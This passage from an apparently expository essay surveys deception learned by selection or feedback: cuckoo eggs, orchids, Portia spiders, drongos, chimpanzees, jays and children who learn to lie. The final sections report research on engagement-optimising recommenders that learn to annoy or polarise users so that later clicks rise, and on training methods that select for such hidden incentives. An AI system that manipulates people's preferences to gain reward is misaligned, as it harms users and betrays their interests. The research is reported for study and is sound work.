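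The team used these results to simulate 1,000 cuckoo eggs laid in randomly chosen drongo nests. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of them. The predicted rate fell to 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on 28 cuckoo eggs and a model that explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions, but the gap between them is large enough that the signatures almost certainly matter.

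Like the crude programs in the 2012 debate, the African cuckoo can fool some targets but not one chosen in advance. Its eggs match drongo eggs in general, but any one egg is a poor match for the eggs in most nests. The cuckoo survives because a female loses little when an egg fails, since she doesn't build a nest or feed chicks. On these figures, if she lays 20 eggs a year, drongos will accept about 1.26 of them, and because predators destroy most nests, she will produce one surviving chick about every four years. Lund and colleagues note that African cuckoos remain fairly common.

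### Fifty years of running level

In an *evolutionary arms race*, each side's improvement puts pressure on the other to improve. Biologists can rarely observe both sides changing. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) did so in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, using photographs of 162 eggs of the cuckoo finch, another brood parasite, and 414 eggs of its host, the tawny-flanked prinia. The eggs came from one district of Zambia and were laid between 1970 and 2020.

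Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias use the difference to spot the foreign egg. If the arms-race account is right, the eggs of both species should become more complex, because added complexity makes a cuckoo finch egg harder to spot and a prinia egg harder to match. Dixit and colleagues found that complexity rose over the period, with no detectable difference in rate between the species. The resemblance did not measurably improve. A classifier that used complexity alone assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species.

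The study is correlational, so something else might have pushed both species in the same direction. The researchers considered predators and a warming climate but thought both were unlikely causes. The main predators are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and body heat, and warmer conditions should favour fewer markings because markings absorb heat. The trend also fluctuated, probably because some years contributed few eggs.

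Both species had probably been changing throughout the fifty years, but the parasite's eggs matched the host's about equally well the whole time, so measuring only the match would not have revealed the change. A manipulator can therefore be improving even when its success rate is steady, as long as its target is improving too.

### Calls that work too well

A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest and is then raised alone by two much smaller foster parents. It needs about as much food as a whole brood. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which one cuckoo chick's calls affected reed warbler parents as much as the calls of an entire warbler brood.

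Such calls are a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one it resembles. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous through experiments with herring gulls, whose chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

To see how such a weakness could evolve, suppose warbler parents follow the rule "the more calling, the more food". Selection tests this rule only over the amount of calling that warbler chicks produce, where it works well. Chicks that exaggerate waste energy, may attract predators and take food from siblings who share their genes. These effects limit their begging, so the parents never needed an upper limit on their response. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest to harm, so it can exaggerate more. The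 orchid scent that attracts male bees more than a female's scent does is a related case, though it seems to work because it is unfamiliar rather than excessive like the cuckoo's call.

The same calls also made red-winged blackbirds bring more food, even though these American birds do not live alongside common cuckoos. This might suggest that the calls work on parents everywhere. Tian and colleagues tested that on barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mostly use the Oriental reed warbler as a host and only rarely a swallow. Over three breeding seasons, they fixed a speaker near each swallow nest and counted how often the parents fed their chicks during an hour of silence, an hour of swallow chicks' calls and an hour of calls from cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers. In the last season, they added calls from a cuckoo chick raised by swallows.

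The researchers expected more feeding, but both parents fed their chicks less often during the calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks. The swallow-raised cuckoo's calls also reduced feeding by fathers but had no clear effect on mothers.

The silent hour always came first, so the order may have affected the comparison with silence. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which may have affected the comparison with swallow calls. But quieter calls should have brought feeding closer to its level during silence, and it fell below that level, so loudness alone is a poor explanation. The evidence about the swallow-raised cuckoo is weaker, because it came from one older chick recorded on a phone. Cuckoo chicks can adjust their calls through experience, which might explain the mothers' response, but one chick isn't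 enough evidence to show that.

The calls of the warbler-raised chicks are a policy fitted to reed warblers. When played to swallows, they work less well than silence. The blackbirds were also a new audience, so it is hard to know in advance where such a policy will carry over.

### Where the information is

The early spider orchid's scent contains 16 compounds that the male bee's antennae detect. Most of the information the orchid holds about the bee is in genes that control which compounds the plant makes and in what amounts. Those genes are common because plants that carried them left more seed. Under the four grades, the orchid has an inherited policy and at most an implicit model of the bee.

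Even a chemist would struggle to learn about the bee from the flower's chemistry without also studying the bee. Researchers had long lists of the compounds in *Ophrys* flowers, but they could not pick out the important ones until they analysed the female's scent and tested the male's antennae. Much of what makes the deception work is also in the male's own nervous system, which turns the orchid's scent into a search, a landing and an attempt to mate.

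To the human eye, the eggs of the African cuckoo population cover the full range of drongo eggs, but each female's eggs cover only a small part of it. The two ranges match only across the whole population, so no single cuckoo carries all the information or needs to know about the match.

These deceptions still have reasons. The orchid makes alkenes because male bees respond to them, and the cuckoo lays speckled eggs because some drongos do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" because no organism needs to have them in mind. They explain why a trick has lasted, but the orchid can't use them to predict anything. If male bees stopped responding to alkenes, orchids would go on making them, and the scent would change only as plants that happened to smell different left more seed.

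## Can animals and children learn to deceive from feedback alone?

An animal can learn to change its behaviour within minutes, whereas natural selection needs generations to change an orchid's scent. *Catch me if you can* (d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of deception that the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed in the 1980s. First-level deception is a genetically fixed feature that is always on display, like the fly-like petal spots of the beetle daisy. Second-level deception is a fixed response to a particular stimulus, as when a mouse smells a predator and freezes. An animal learns third-level deception through operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen some actions and punishments weaken others. Only fourth-level deception involves an intention to deceive.

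d'Isa and colleagues' example of the third level is a gull that drums on the ground with its feet. The vibrations resemble those of a digging mole, so worms come to the surface to escape, and the gull eats them. On this account the gull drums on purpose, because it has learned that worms follow, but it needs no idea of moles or of why the worms come up. This is feedback optimization within a single life, and it can produce much more elaborate deception than foot-drumming.

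### A spider that tries out signals

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders in their own webs. It plucks and slaps the silk, and the resident, which relies on vibrations rather than sight, often reacts as if the web had caught an insect. When the resident comes close enough, *Portia* lunges. Different species respond to different vibrations, though, and *Portia* attacks almost every kind of web-building spider between a tenth of its own size and twice its size. Robert Jackson explains in *What is that Spider Thinking?* that *Portia* has inborn signals for some common prey. It uses trial and error for the rest, and whenever an inborn signal fails.

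*Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (Jackson and Wilcox, 1993) uses observations and experiments to show how *Portia* chooses its signals. *Portia* begins by broadcasting many different signals, then narrows them down using the resident's feedback, which it can feel through the web, see, or both. Once a signal gets the right response, *Portia* keeps repeating it.

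Meals would be poor feedback for this trial-and-error search, because each victim provides at most one, and only at the end. *Portia* uses the victim's movements instead, and which movement it needs depends on the victim. A small spider can come running, but a large one might kill *Portia*, so the large one has to approach slowly or stay calm while *Portia* walks up to it. Long-legged spiders called pholcids defend themselves as soon as something touches a leg, and Jackson describes how *Portia* coaxes them into a position that exposes the body. Trial and error can find the signal that produces each movement, but *Portia* must already have some way of telling a useful movement from a dangerous one. Natural selection probably produced most of that ability, since a spider that has to learn it from scratch may be killed first.

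Jackson concedes that it is easy to imagine a mindless robot doing all this, but *Portia* can do more than trial and error. In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which a spider on top of a tower could see two boxes, one with lures made from dead prey and the other with pieces of leaf. To reach the lures, it had to climb down, walk away from them and choose the right one of two walkways. The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the top of the tower. In a single trial each, with no practice, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and only 15 chose the wrong one.

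The spiders must have kept some record of where the prey was. Daniel Dennett distinguishes Skinnerian creatures, which learn by trying actions out, from Popperian creatures, which can work out a solution before acting. Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian. The experiment shows that an animal can use trial and error for one task and plan ahead for another, but it is not evidence of theory of mind, because keeping a record of where prey is doesn't require representing what the prey believes.

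### Parents that train an impostor

Soon after hatching, a chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian brood parasite, pushes its host's young out of the nest. It then has no host chicks to imitate, yet its begging calls match theirs, whether it is raised by the main host, the superb fairy-wren, or a secondary host, the buff-rumped thornbill. To find out how, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues moved cuckoo eggs into thornbill nests (*Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, 2008).

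All the cuckoo chicks began with the fairy-wren call, even those in thornbill nests that had never met a fairy-wren. The calls of the chicks in thornbill nests then became more variable and quickly came to resemble thornbill calls. Langmore and colleagues concluded that the foster parents had shaped the calls, presumably by bringing more food in response to some than to others. On this account, the chick inherits one call, varies it and keeps the versions that get it fed, so its information about thornbill calls comes from the birds it is deceiving.

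Experiments with budgerigars support the idea that food rewards can shape a bird's calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes how experimenters rewarded budgerigars for calls that came closer and closer to a target sound. The birds' calls moved towards the target even though nobody played it to them. In a later experiment the birds also heard the target, and they learned to match it faster. Budgerigars are parrots, which are unusually good at learning sounds, so these results show only that the mechanism is possible in birds. The later experiment also suggests that the cuckoo chick would learn faster if it left one of its rivals in the nest to listen to, though it would then have to share the food.

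### Crying wolf in several voices

Fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari steal food by giving false alarm calls. They follow meerkats and birds called pied babblers while they forage. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and the other animals run for cover. Sometimes, when a meerkat or babbler has found a large piece of food, the drongo gives the alarm with no predator around and takes the food the animal drops. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight.

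Listeners stop responding to an alarm that is false too often. But a drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, tested whether this variety keeps listeners responding to false alarms. They gave food to each of 22 babblers and played it three alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three alarms were of the same type, the babbler went back to its food sooner after the third. When the third was of a different type, the babbler stayed away from its food about as long as before.

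The team also watched wild drongos make repeated attempts to rob the same target on 151 occasions. According to the paper, the birds changed their call 74 ± 6% of the time. National Geographic (2014) instead reported that they did so on 74 of the 151 occasions, which would be about half.

Frequent switching does not show that drongos use feedback, because a drongo that switched calls at random would also keep its victims from getting used to any one call. The evidence for feedback is that drongos were more likely to switch calls after a failed theft, and that after a failure they succeeded more often if they switched. Both differences are only just statistically significant, and the second is based on 60 attempts. The drongos also chose when to switch, so the attempts with and without a switch may have differed in other ways. The evidence from the babbler experiment that switching works is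 stronger than the field evidence that drongos switch because of feedback.

Tom Flower told Live Science, in *Sly Birds Cleverly 'Cry Wolf' to Steal Food*, that drongos might be following a simple rule of thumb, repeating a call that succeeds and changing one that fails. To do this, a drongo needs to remember only its last call and whether it worked. Unlike the email program, which needed a trick to keep working for months, a drongo can abandon a call after one failure because it has others ready. It may still run out of effective calls eventually, since Flower and his colleagues point out that victims could get used to the whole repertoire or learn to recognise individual liars.

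### Reading minds and reading behaviour

Some researchers take flexible deception as evidence of theory of mind. But the animal may have only a behavioural model. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) calls this behaviour reading. For example, an animal may have learned that rivals don't go for food that has stayed out of their line of gaze. It can use this to decide where to leave food without any concept of seeing.

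The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that most experiments on animals cannot distinguish a mind reader from a behaviour reader. A mind reader has to infer what a rival knows from a cue, such as which way the rival was facing. If c is the cue, m the mental state and b the predicted behaviour, the mind reader works out m = f(c) and then b = g(m). A behaviour reader predicts behaviour directly from the cue, with b = h(c). If h(c) equals g(f(c)) for every cue in the experiment, both animals make the same predictions, and repeating the experiment will not tell them apart.

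d'Isa and colleagues' study of wild mice illustrates the problem. They put feeding boxes with a single entrance tube near a forest outside Warsaw and filmed 143 encounters involving black-striped mice. In 21 of them, a mouse that was in a box when another approached through the tube moved to one side of the opening. In the most elaborate cases, it kept still until the newcomer had gone past and then slipped out behind it. The first such dodges took place before any fights in the boxes, so the mice had not learned them from fights there. The researchers also thought instinct an unlikely explanation, partly because the mice adjusted their timing to what the newcomer did. They suggest that the mice were deceiving intentionally, which in their view requires theory of mind, but present this as a hypothesis.

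In 12 of the 21 cases, though, the mouse only moved aside. In the longer sequences, it may have predicted where the other mouse would run and left when the exit was clear. Even if the researchers are right to rule out instinct and conditioning, behaviour reading and theory of mind would both remain possible explanations.

Santino, the chimpanzee Osvath and Karvonen studied, is a harder case. He was the dominant male at a Swedish zoo and liked to throw stones and pieces of concrete at visitors. Three times at the start of the 2010 season, he put on an aggressive display before trying to throw, and each time the guide moved the group back. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked towards them calmly with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite, and threw once he was within range. He later began hiding projectiles under heaps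 of hay, which he prepared near the visitors' area while no visitors were there.

Santino had feedback, since he had lost the chance to throw after each of three displays. But feedback alone does not explain why he thought of hay, which he had apparently never used in this way before. He seems to have predicted what future visitors would do, so he probably had at least a model of their behaviour. It is less clear whether he also thought about what they believed, because expecting people to stay close when they can't see any stones would be enough reason to use the hay.

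### Jays that hide their food again

Western scrub-jays bury food and steal what other jays have buried. A jay that was watched while hiding food often returns later, when it is alone, and moves the food elsewhere. It seems to understand what the onlooker knows. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012), Elske van der Vaart and colleagues simulated a bird that could not attribute mental states. The virtual bird became stressed when an onlooker was present, particularly a dominant one, and when it failed to find food it had hidden. Stress made it want to hide more food and also caused memory errors.

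In simulations of two experiments, the virtual bird moved its food in much the same pattern as real jays. Its behaviour depended on whether another bird had watched, how dominant that bird was and how close that bird was to the food, but the virtual bird was not following a strategy to prevent theft. The match shows that the simulated mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern, though real jays may produce it differently.

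The stress model predicts that jays hide more food when stressed. James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested this in 2013. They confirmed that jays prefer to move food that another bird has watched them hide, but found no evidence that stress increases hiding. This is a good argument against the stress model, but it leaves open other explanations that don't require theory of mind, such as a learned rule to move food after being watched. A jay might also be a factive mindreader, tracking only what its rival has seen.

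To answer Penn and Povinelli's objection, experimenters need a cue that the animal has never seen others respond to. One proposal is to let the animal try on two visors that look different from each other. Both appear opaque from outside, but the wearer can see through one of them. The animal then meets people wearing the visors. If it treats only the person in the see-through visor as able to see, it must be drawing on its own experience, because it never saw how people behave in either visor before the test.

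Fumihiro Kano and colleagues did something similar with great apes in 2019, using a barrier instead of visors. Some apes had learned that they could see through the barrier from close up, while others had learned that it was opaque. All the apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a man was behind such a barrier. Those that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. A sceptic can still say that the apes had learned a rule about what anyone behind the barrier can do, but that rule is quite close to a concept of seeing.

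### Children who lie and children who lock the box

Researchers can measure children's theory of mind by asking them questions, usually in a false-belief test such as the one with Sally's marble, which most children begin to pass at around four. In 1992 Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared two ways for a child to keep a treat from a thief. The child could lock the box, which is sabotage, or tell the thief that the open box was locked, which is deception. Only the lie works by changing what the thief believes. Autistic children could generally use sabotage but had much more trouble with deception than other children of similar mental ability. The children's success at deception was also related to how they did on false-belief tests.

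Lying may require theory of mind, but it also requires the child to hold back the true answer. James Russell and colleagues (1991) tested three- and four-year-olds and autistic children with two boxes, one of which contained a sweet that only the child could see. The child pointed to a box for an opponent to open and got whatever was in the other one. Many of the three-year-olds and autistic children pointed to the sweet and lost it, and some kept doing so for 20 rounds. Later research found that three-year-olds do better on such tasks if they use an arrow or marker instead of a finger. Part of their difficulty may therefore be the strong habit of pointing at what they want.

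Twenty rounds may also be too few. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues had children averaging just under three years old play a similar game against an adult, ten rounds a day for ten days. At first the children showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most were deceiving consistently. This is probably the closest to a direct test of whether children can learn deception from feedback. Children with better theory of mind and better self-control learned faster. The game requires only the rule "show her the empty one", so winning does not prove that a child was thinking about the adult's beliefs.

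Ding and another group of colleagues had already shown in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) that teaching theory of mind can have the same effect. They selected three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, then taught some of them about beliefs and other mental states and the rest about physical concepts. The children taught about mental states then lied more than the others, and the effect lasted for over a month. Theory of mind can therefore cause a child to start deceiving, but the ten-day experiment suggests that practice can too.

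Outside the laboratory, children seem to deceive before they can pass false-belief tests. Paul Newton, Vasudevi Reddy and Ray Bull (2000) collected mothers' reports of deception by three- and four-year-olds and found that children who failed the tests deceived in much the same ways as those who passed. They also followed one child from the age of two and a half, who was already deceiving in a variety of ways. They argued that children learn to deceive because situations call for it. The evidence is weakened by the fact that a mother can mistake a wish or a joke for a lie. Still, "I didn't do it" is easy to learn from its results, since a child who sometimes escapes a telling-off by saying it has a reason to say it again.

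Two meta-analyses from 2021 found a weak correlation, around 0.2, between children's lying and their theory of mind. Differences in theory-of-mind scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in lying. If most childhood lies depended on understanding false beliefs, the correlation would probably be stronger. But theory of mind may still be important, because a child may know how to lie and decide not to. The tests are also short and imprecise, which weakens any correlation.

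Theory of mind seems to matter more once the listener asks questions. Victoria Talwar, Heidi Gordon and Kang Lee (2007) told children aged 6 to 11 not to look at the answer to a trivia question, then left them alone with it. About half looked, and most of those denied it. Many then gave themselves away by answering follow-up questions with details they could only have known from looking. Children who were better at working out what one person thinks about another person's thoughts were also better at keeping their answers consistent with their denial.

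A denial can become a habit because the same situation recurs, the result is quick, and a failed attempt usually has minor consequences. The same is true of a drongo's alarm or a cuckoo chick's call. A child gets much less chance to practise keeping up a lie under new questions. She has to answer as someone who had not looked would answer, and she may never have been asked the question before. She faces a similar problem with Sodian and Frith's thief, because telling him that the box is locked is useless if he has just seen it open. With enough practice a child might learn a separate rule for each of these cases, but to get them right the first time she probably has to keep track of what the other person knows and believes.

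## Do recommender systems that optimise engagement manipulate their users?

Social media feeds get quick feedback far more often than any child or drongo does. One of China's largest short-video apps has more than 400 million daily users. It shows a typical user about 400 videos a day and can register whether the user watches each one or swipes it away.

### From one swipe to the next video

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how this app chooses what to show. When a user needs more videos, the recommender narrows billions down to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how she would respond, such as how long she would watch and whether she would like or share the video. It combines these predictions into a score and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. The platform logs her reactions and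 regularly updates its models on the logs, so her reactions affect which videos she sees later.

In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a cat photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 and 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The insulting post therefore ranks above the photo, even if the only reply the user would write is a complaint.

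Companies optimise engagement because they need something they can measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms earn money from advertising and want to keep people entertained, but that this goal is too general for choosing between two posts.

Of the four grades of manipulator, the predictors fit the one with a behavioural model. They use a profile of the user, a long list of numbers inferred from her past engagement, to predict what she will watch, like and share. None of those numbers needs to represent a belief. The recommender can predict that she will watch a video about vaccines to the end without representing whether she is frightened, amused or interested because she is a nurse.

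### Exploiting a weakness or creating one

A ranker that scores each video by the user's immediate reaction can exploit weaknesses that users already have. If a man can't scroll past footage of car crashes, he will get more of it, much as a cuckoo chick gets more food because warbler parents already respond to begging. He may become even more interested in crashes by next month, but only as a side effect, because that change doesn't improve the ranker's score.

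Long-horizon optimization can reward the change itself. Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to maximise the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₂ from the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reaction matters.

For example, suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and the recommender has 30 articles to show her. Each right-wing article also annoys her enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value, up to 75%. A short-horizon ranker shows her only left-wing articles and gets 12 clicks on average. A recommender that starts with seven right-wing articles gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but about 17 from the 23 left-wing articles that follow. If later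 clicks count nearly as much as early ones, annoying her first is the better policy for maximising clicks.

### The path through the user

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to identify such opportunities before anyone trains a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, which uses separate symbols for decisions and rewards, and arrows from each variable to those it affects. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. The system's choice can then change its expected reward by changing the variable.

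*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents this diagram for media feeds. A recommendation can change the user's interests. Those interests affect whether she clicks on later recommendations, and the recommender is rewarded for those clicks. The user's interests are therefore on the path from recommendation to reward, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them.

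Kasirzadeh and Evans use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why a user's interests need their own place in the diagram. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her interest affects the reward even though the recommender has no record of it. A system can therefore have an incentive to change something in a person's mind that it does not represent.

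An instrumental control incentive only means that changing the variable could affect the reward. For *user tampering* to be learnable, Kasirzadeh and Evans also require that some achievable change in the user's interests would increase the expected reward. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

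This definition covers helpful influence as well as harmful influence. A music service that plays a newcomer easy jazz so that she will enjoy more difficult jazz later also counts as tampering. That doesn't settle whether the service manipulates her, and many listeners would welcome this kind of influence.

### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users with a recommender that chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. It made 30 recommendations to each user and earned a point for every click. Its only information was how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on. The researchers trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. Citing earlier research on social media users, they also assumed that articles from the opposing side gradually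 make a user keener on her own side.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these rarely got clicks. For the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences didn't respond to this treatment, and the recommender mostly showed them articles they already liked. The strategy also carried over to users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

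A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It chose the first ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning still learned to polarise users when a safer policy earned almost as much reward. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the simple recommender also polarised users a little by accident, since about a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side.

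Short-horizon ranking can also shift preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A long-horizon recommender drove nearly everyone towards one such taste, and a short-horizon one did the same to a lesser degree. When users got random recommendations, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

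The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-horizon one. When Carroll and colleagues rated the same content by the preferences that users had at the start, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the short-horizon one 1.99. The simulated users were more engaged with content that they would initially have found worthless. But opera might also score low by the old preferences of someone who has learned to love it, so a low score is not enough to prove harm.

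### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

A company might try to avoid the problem by rewarding its recommender only for immediate reactions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated whether that is enough. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes who its readers are or what they like. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the learner's performance, and it is also *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent.

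The simplest test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for more later, like the recommender that annoys a user to get clicks afterwards.

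Ordinary learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, learners then often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. A learner that was cooperating had probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tended to score well when the method compared learners, and the method copied it.

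Even without this selection, short-horizon training was not always reliable. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when the good results of its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited those results to the current move.

The researchers also simulated a news site with a recommender trained to predict clicks. Readers grew more interested in whatever topic they saw, and they visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The simulation made their interests drift even under ordinary training, but with population-based training they drifted faster and further, and the predictions improved faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less below it, so changing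 the readers seems to have helped only fairly accurate predictors.

Something similar could happen at a company that uses A/B tests to choose between ranking algorithms. Each algorithm may optimise only for the next click, but if the company keeps whichever version brings more people back after a month, it selects for anything that has that effect, including changes in the users. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and the selection may be weak because a company compares far fewer versions than an automated method can.

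None of these simulations shows that real recommenders change people's preferences to get more clicks, because in each the researchers assumed that recommendations would change users. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. A learner can also fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little data or capacity, or because improving its predictions increases its reward more. One article's effect on what someone clicks months later is probably too small to detect without a huge number of people, though a platform with hundreds of millions of users might detect it.

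### What people click on and what they say they want

There is better evidence from real platforms that engagement ranking exploits reactions people already have. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from accounts the user follows. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each feed for each of 806 American users, mixed the tweets together and asked the users about each one.

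The researchers measured differences in units of standard deviation (SD), which is based on how much the answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). They made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and worsened their opinion of the other side (0.17 SD), but also made them slightly happier (0.12 SD).

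Milli and colleagues also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, users rated the engagement feed's tweets 0.06 SD higher overall, but its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, the ranking seems to get attention by showing people things they would rather not see. That fits the working definition of manipulation reasonably well, though the effect is modest and doesn't extend to tweets in general.

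People's stated wishes are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might have given a better result. Still, a feed that follows people's stated wishes could end up showing them mainly views they already agree with.

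One objection is that engagement often reflects what people want. Milli and colleagues summarise studies which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. Many people had suspected for years that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers to these channels, but the viewers may have been looking for them. Similarly, a person who says in a survey that she wants less celebrity gossip, but reads it every evening, may be giving the more flattering answer.

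Epstein and colleagues provide evidence on both sides of this argument. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm amplified when choosing from those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

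The objection appears to hold better for likes than for replies. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm gives replies heavy weight, so it could learn to show people more of these posts. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 961 reactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the causal explanation.

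### Do feeds change attitudes?

Asking people how a tweet made them feel doesn't measure whether months of such tweets change them. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that limited reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on these attitudes either.

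An experiment that turns an algorithm off may miss effects the algorithm has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested turning it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

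When users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, their engagement rose by 0.14 SD and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, about 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

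Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed, so they went on seeing many of the same people. This explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

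The experiment shows that a feed can change attitudes, at least on one platform at one time. It doesn't show that the algorithm produced those changes because they increased engagement. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, which might reflect the reactions those posts got or the preferences of the company's owner. Nobody tested whether users who became more conservative were then easier to engage. The newly followed accounts come closer to manipulation, because they are a lasting change that affects what the user sees later.

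In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a longer experiment with the opposite aim. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another added news from a range of reliable sources.

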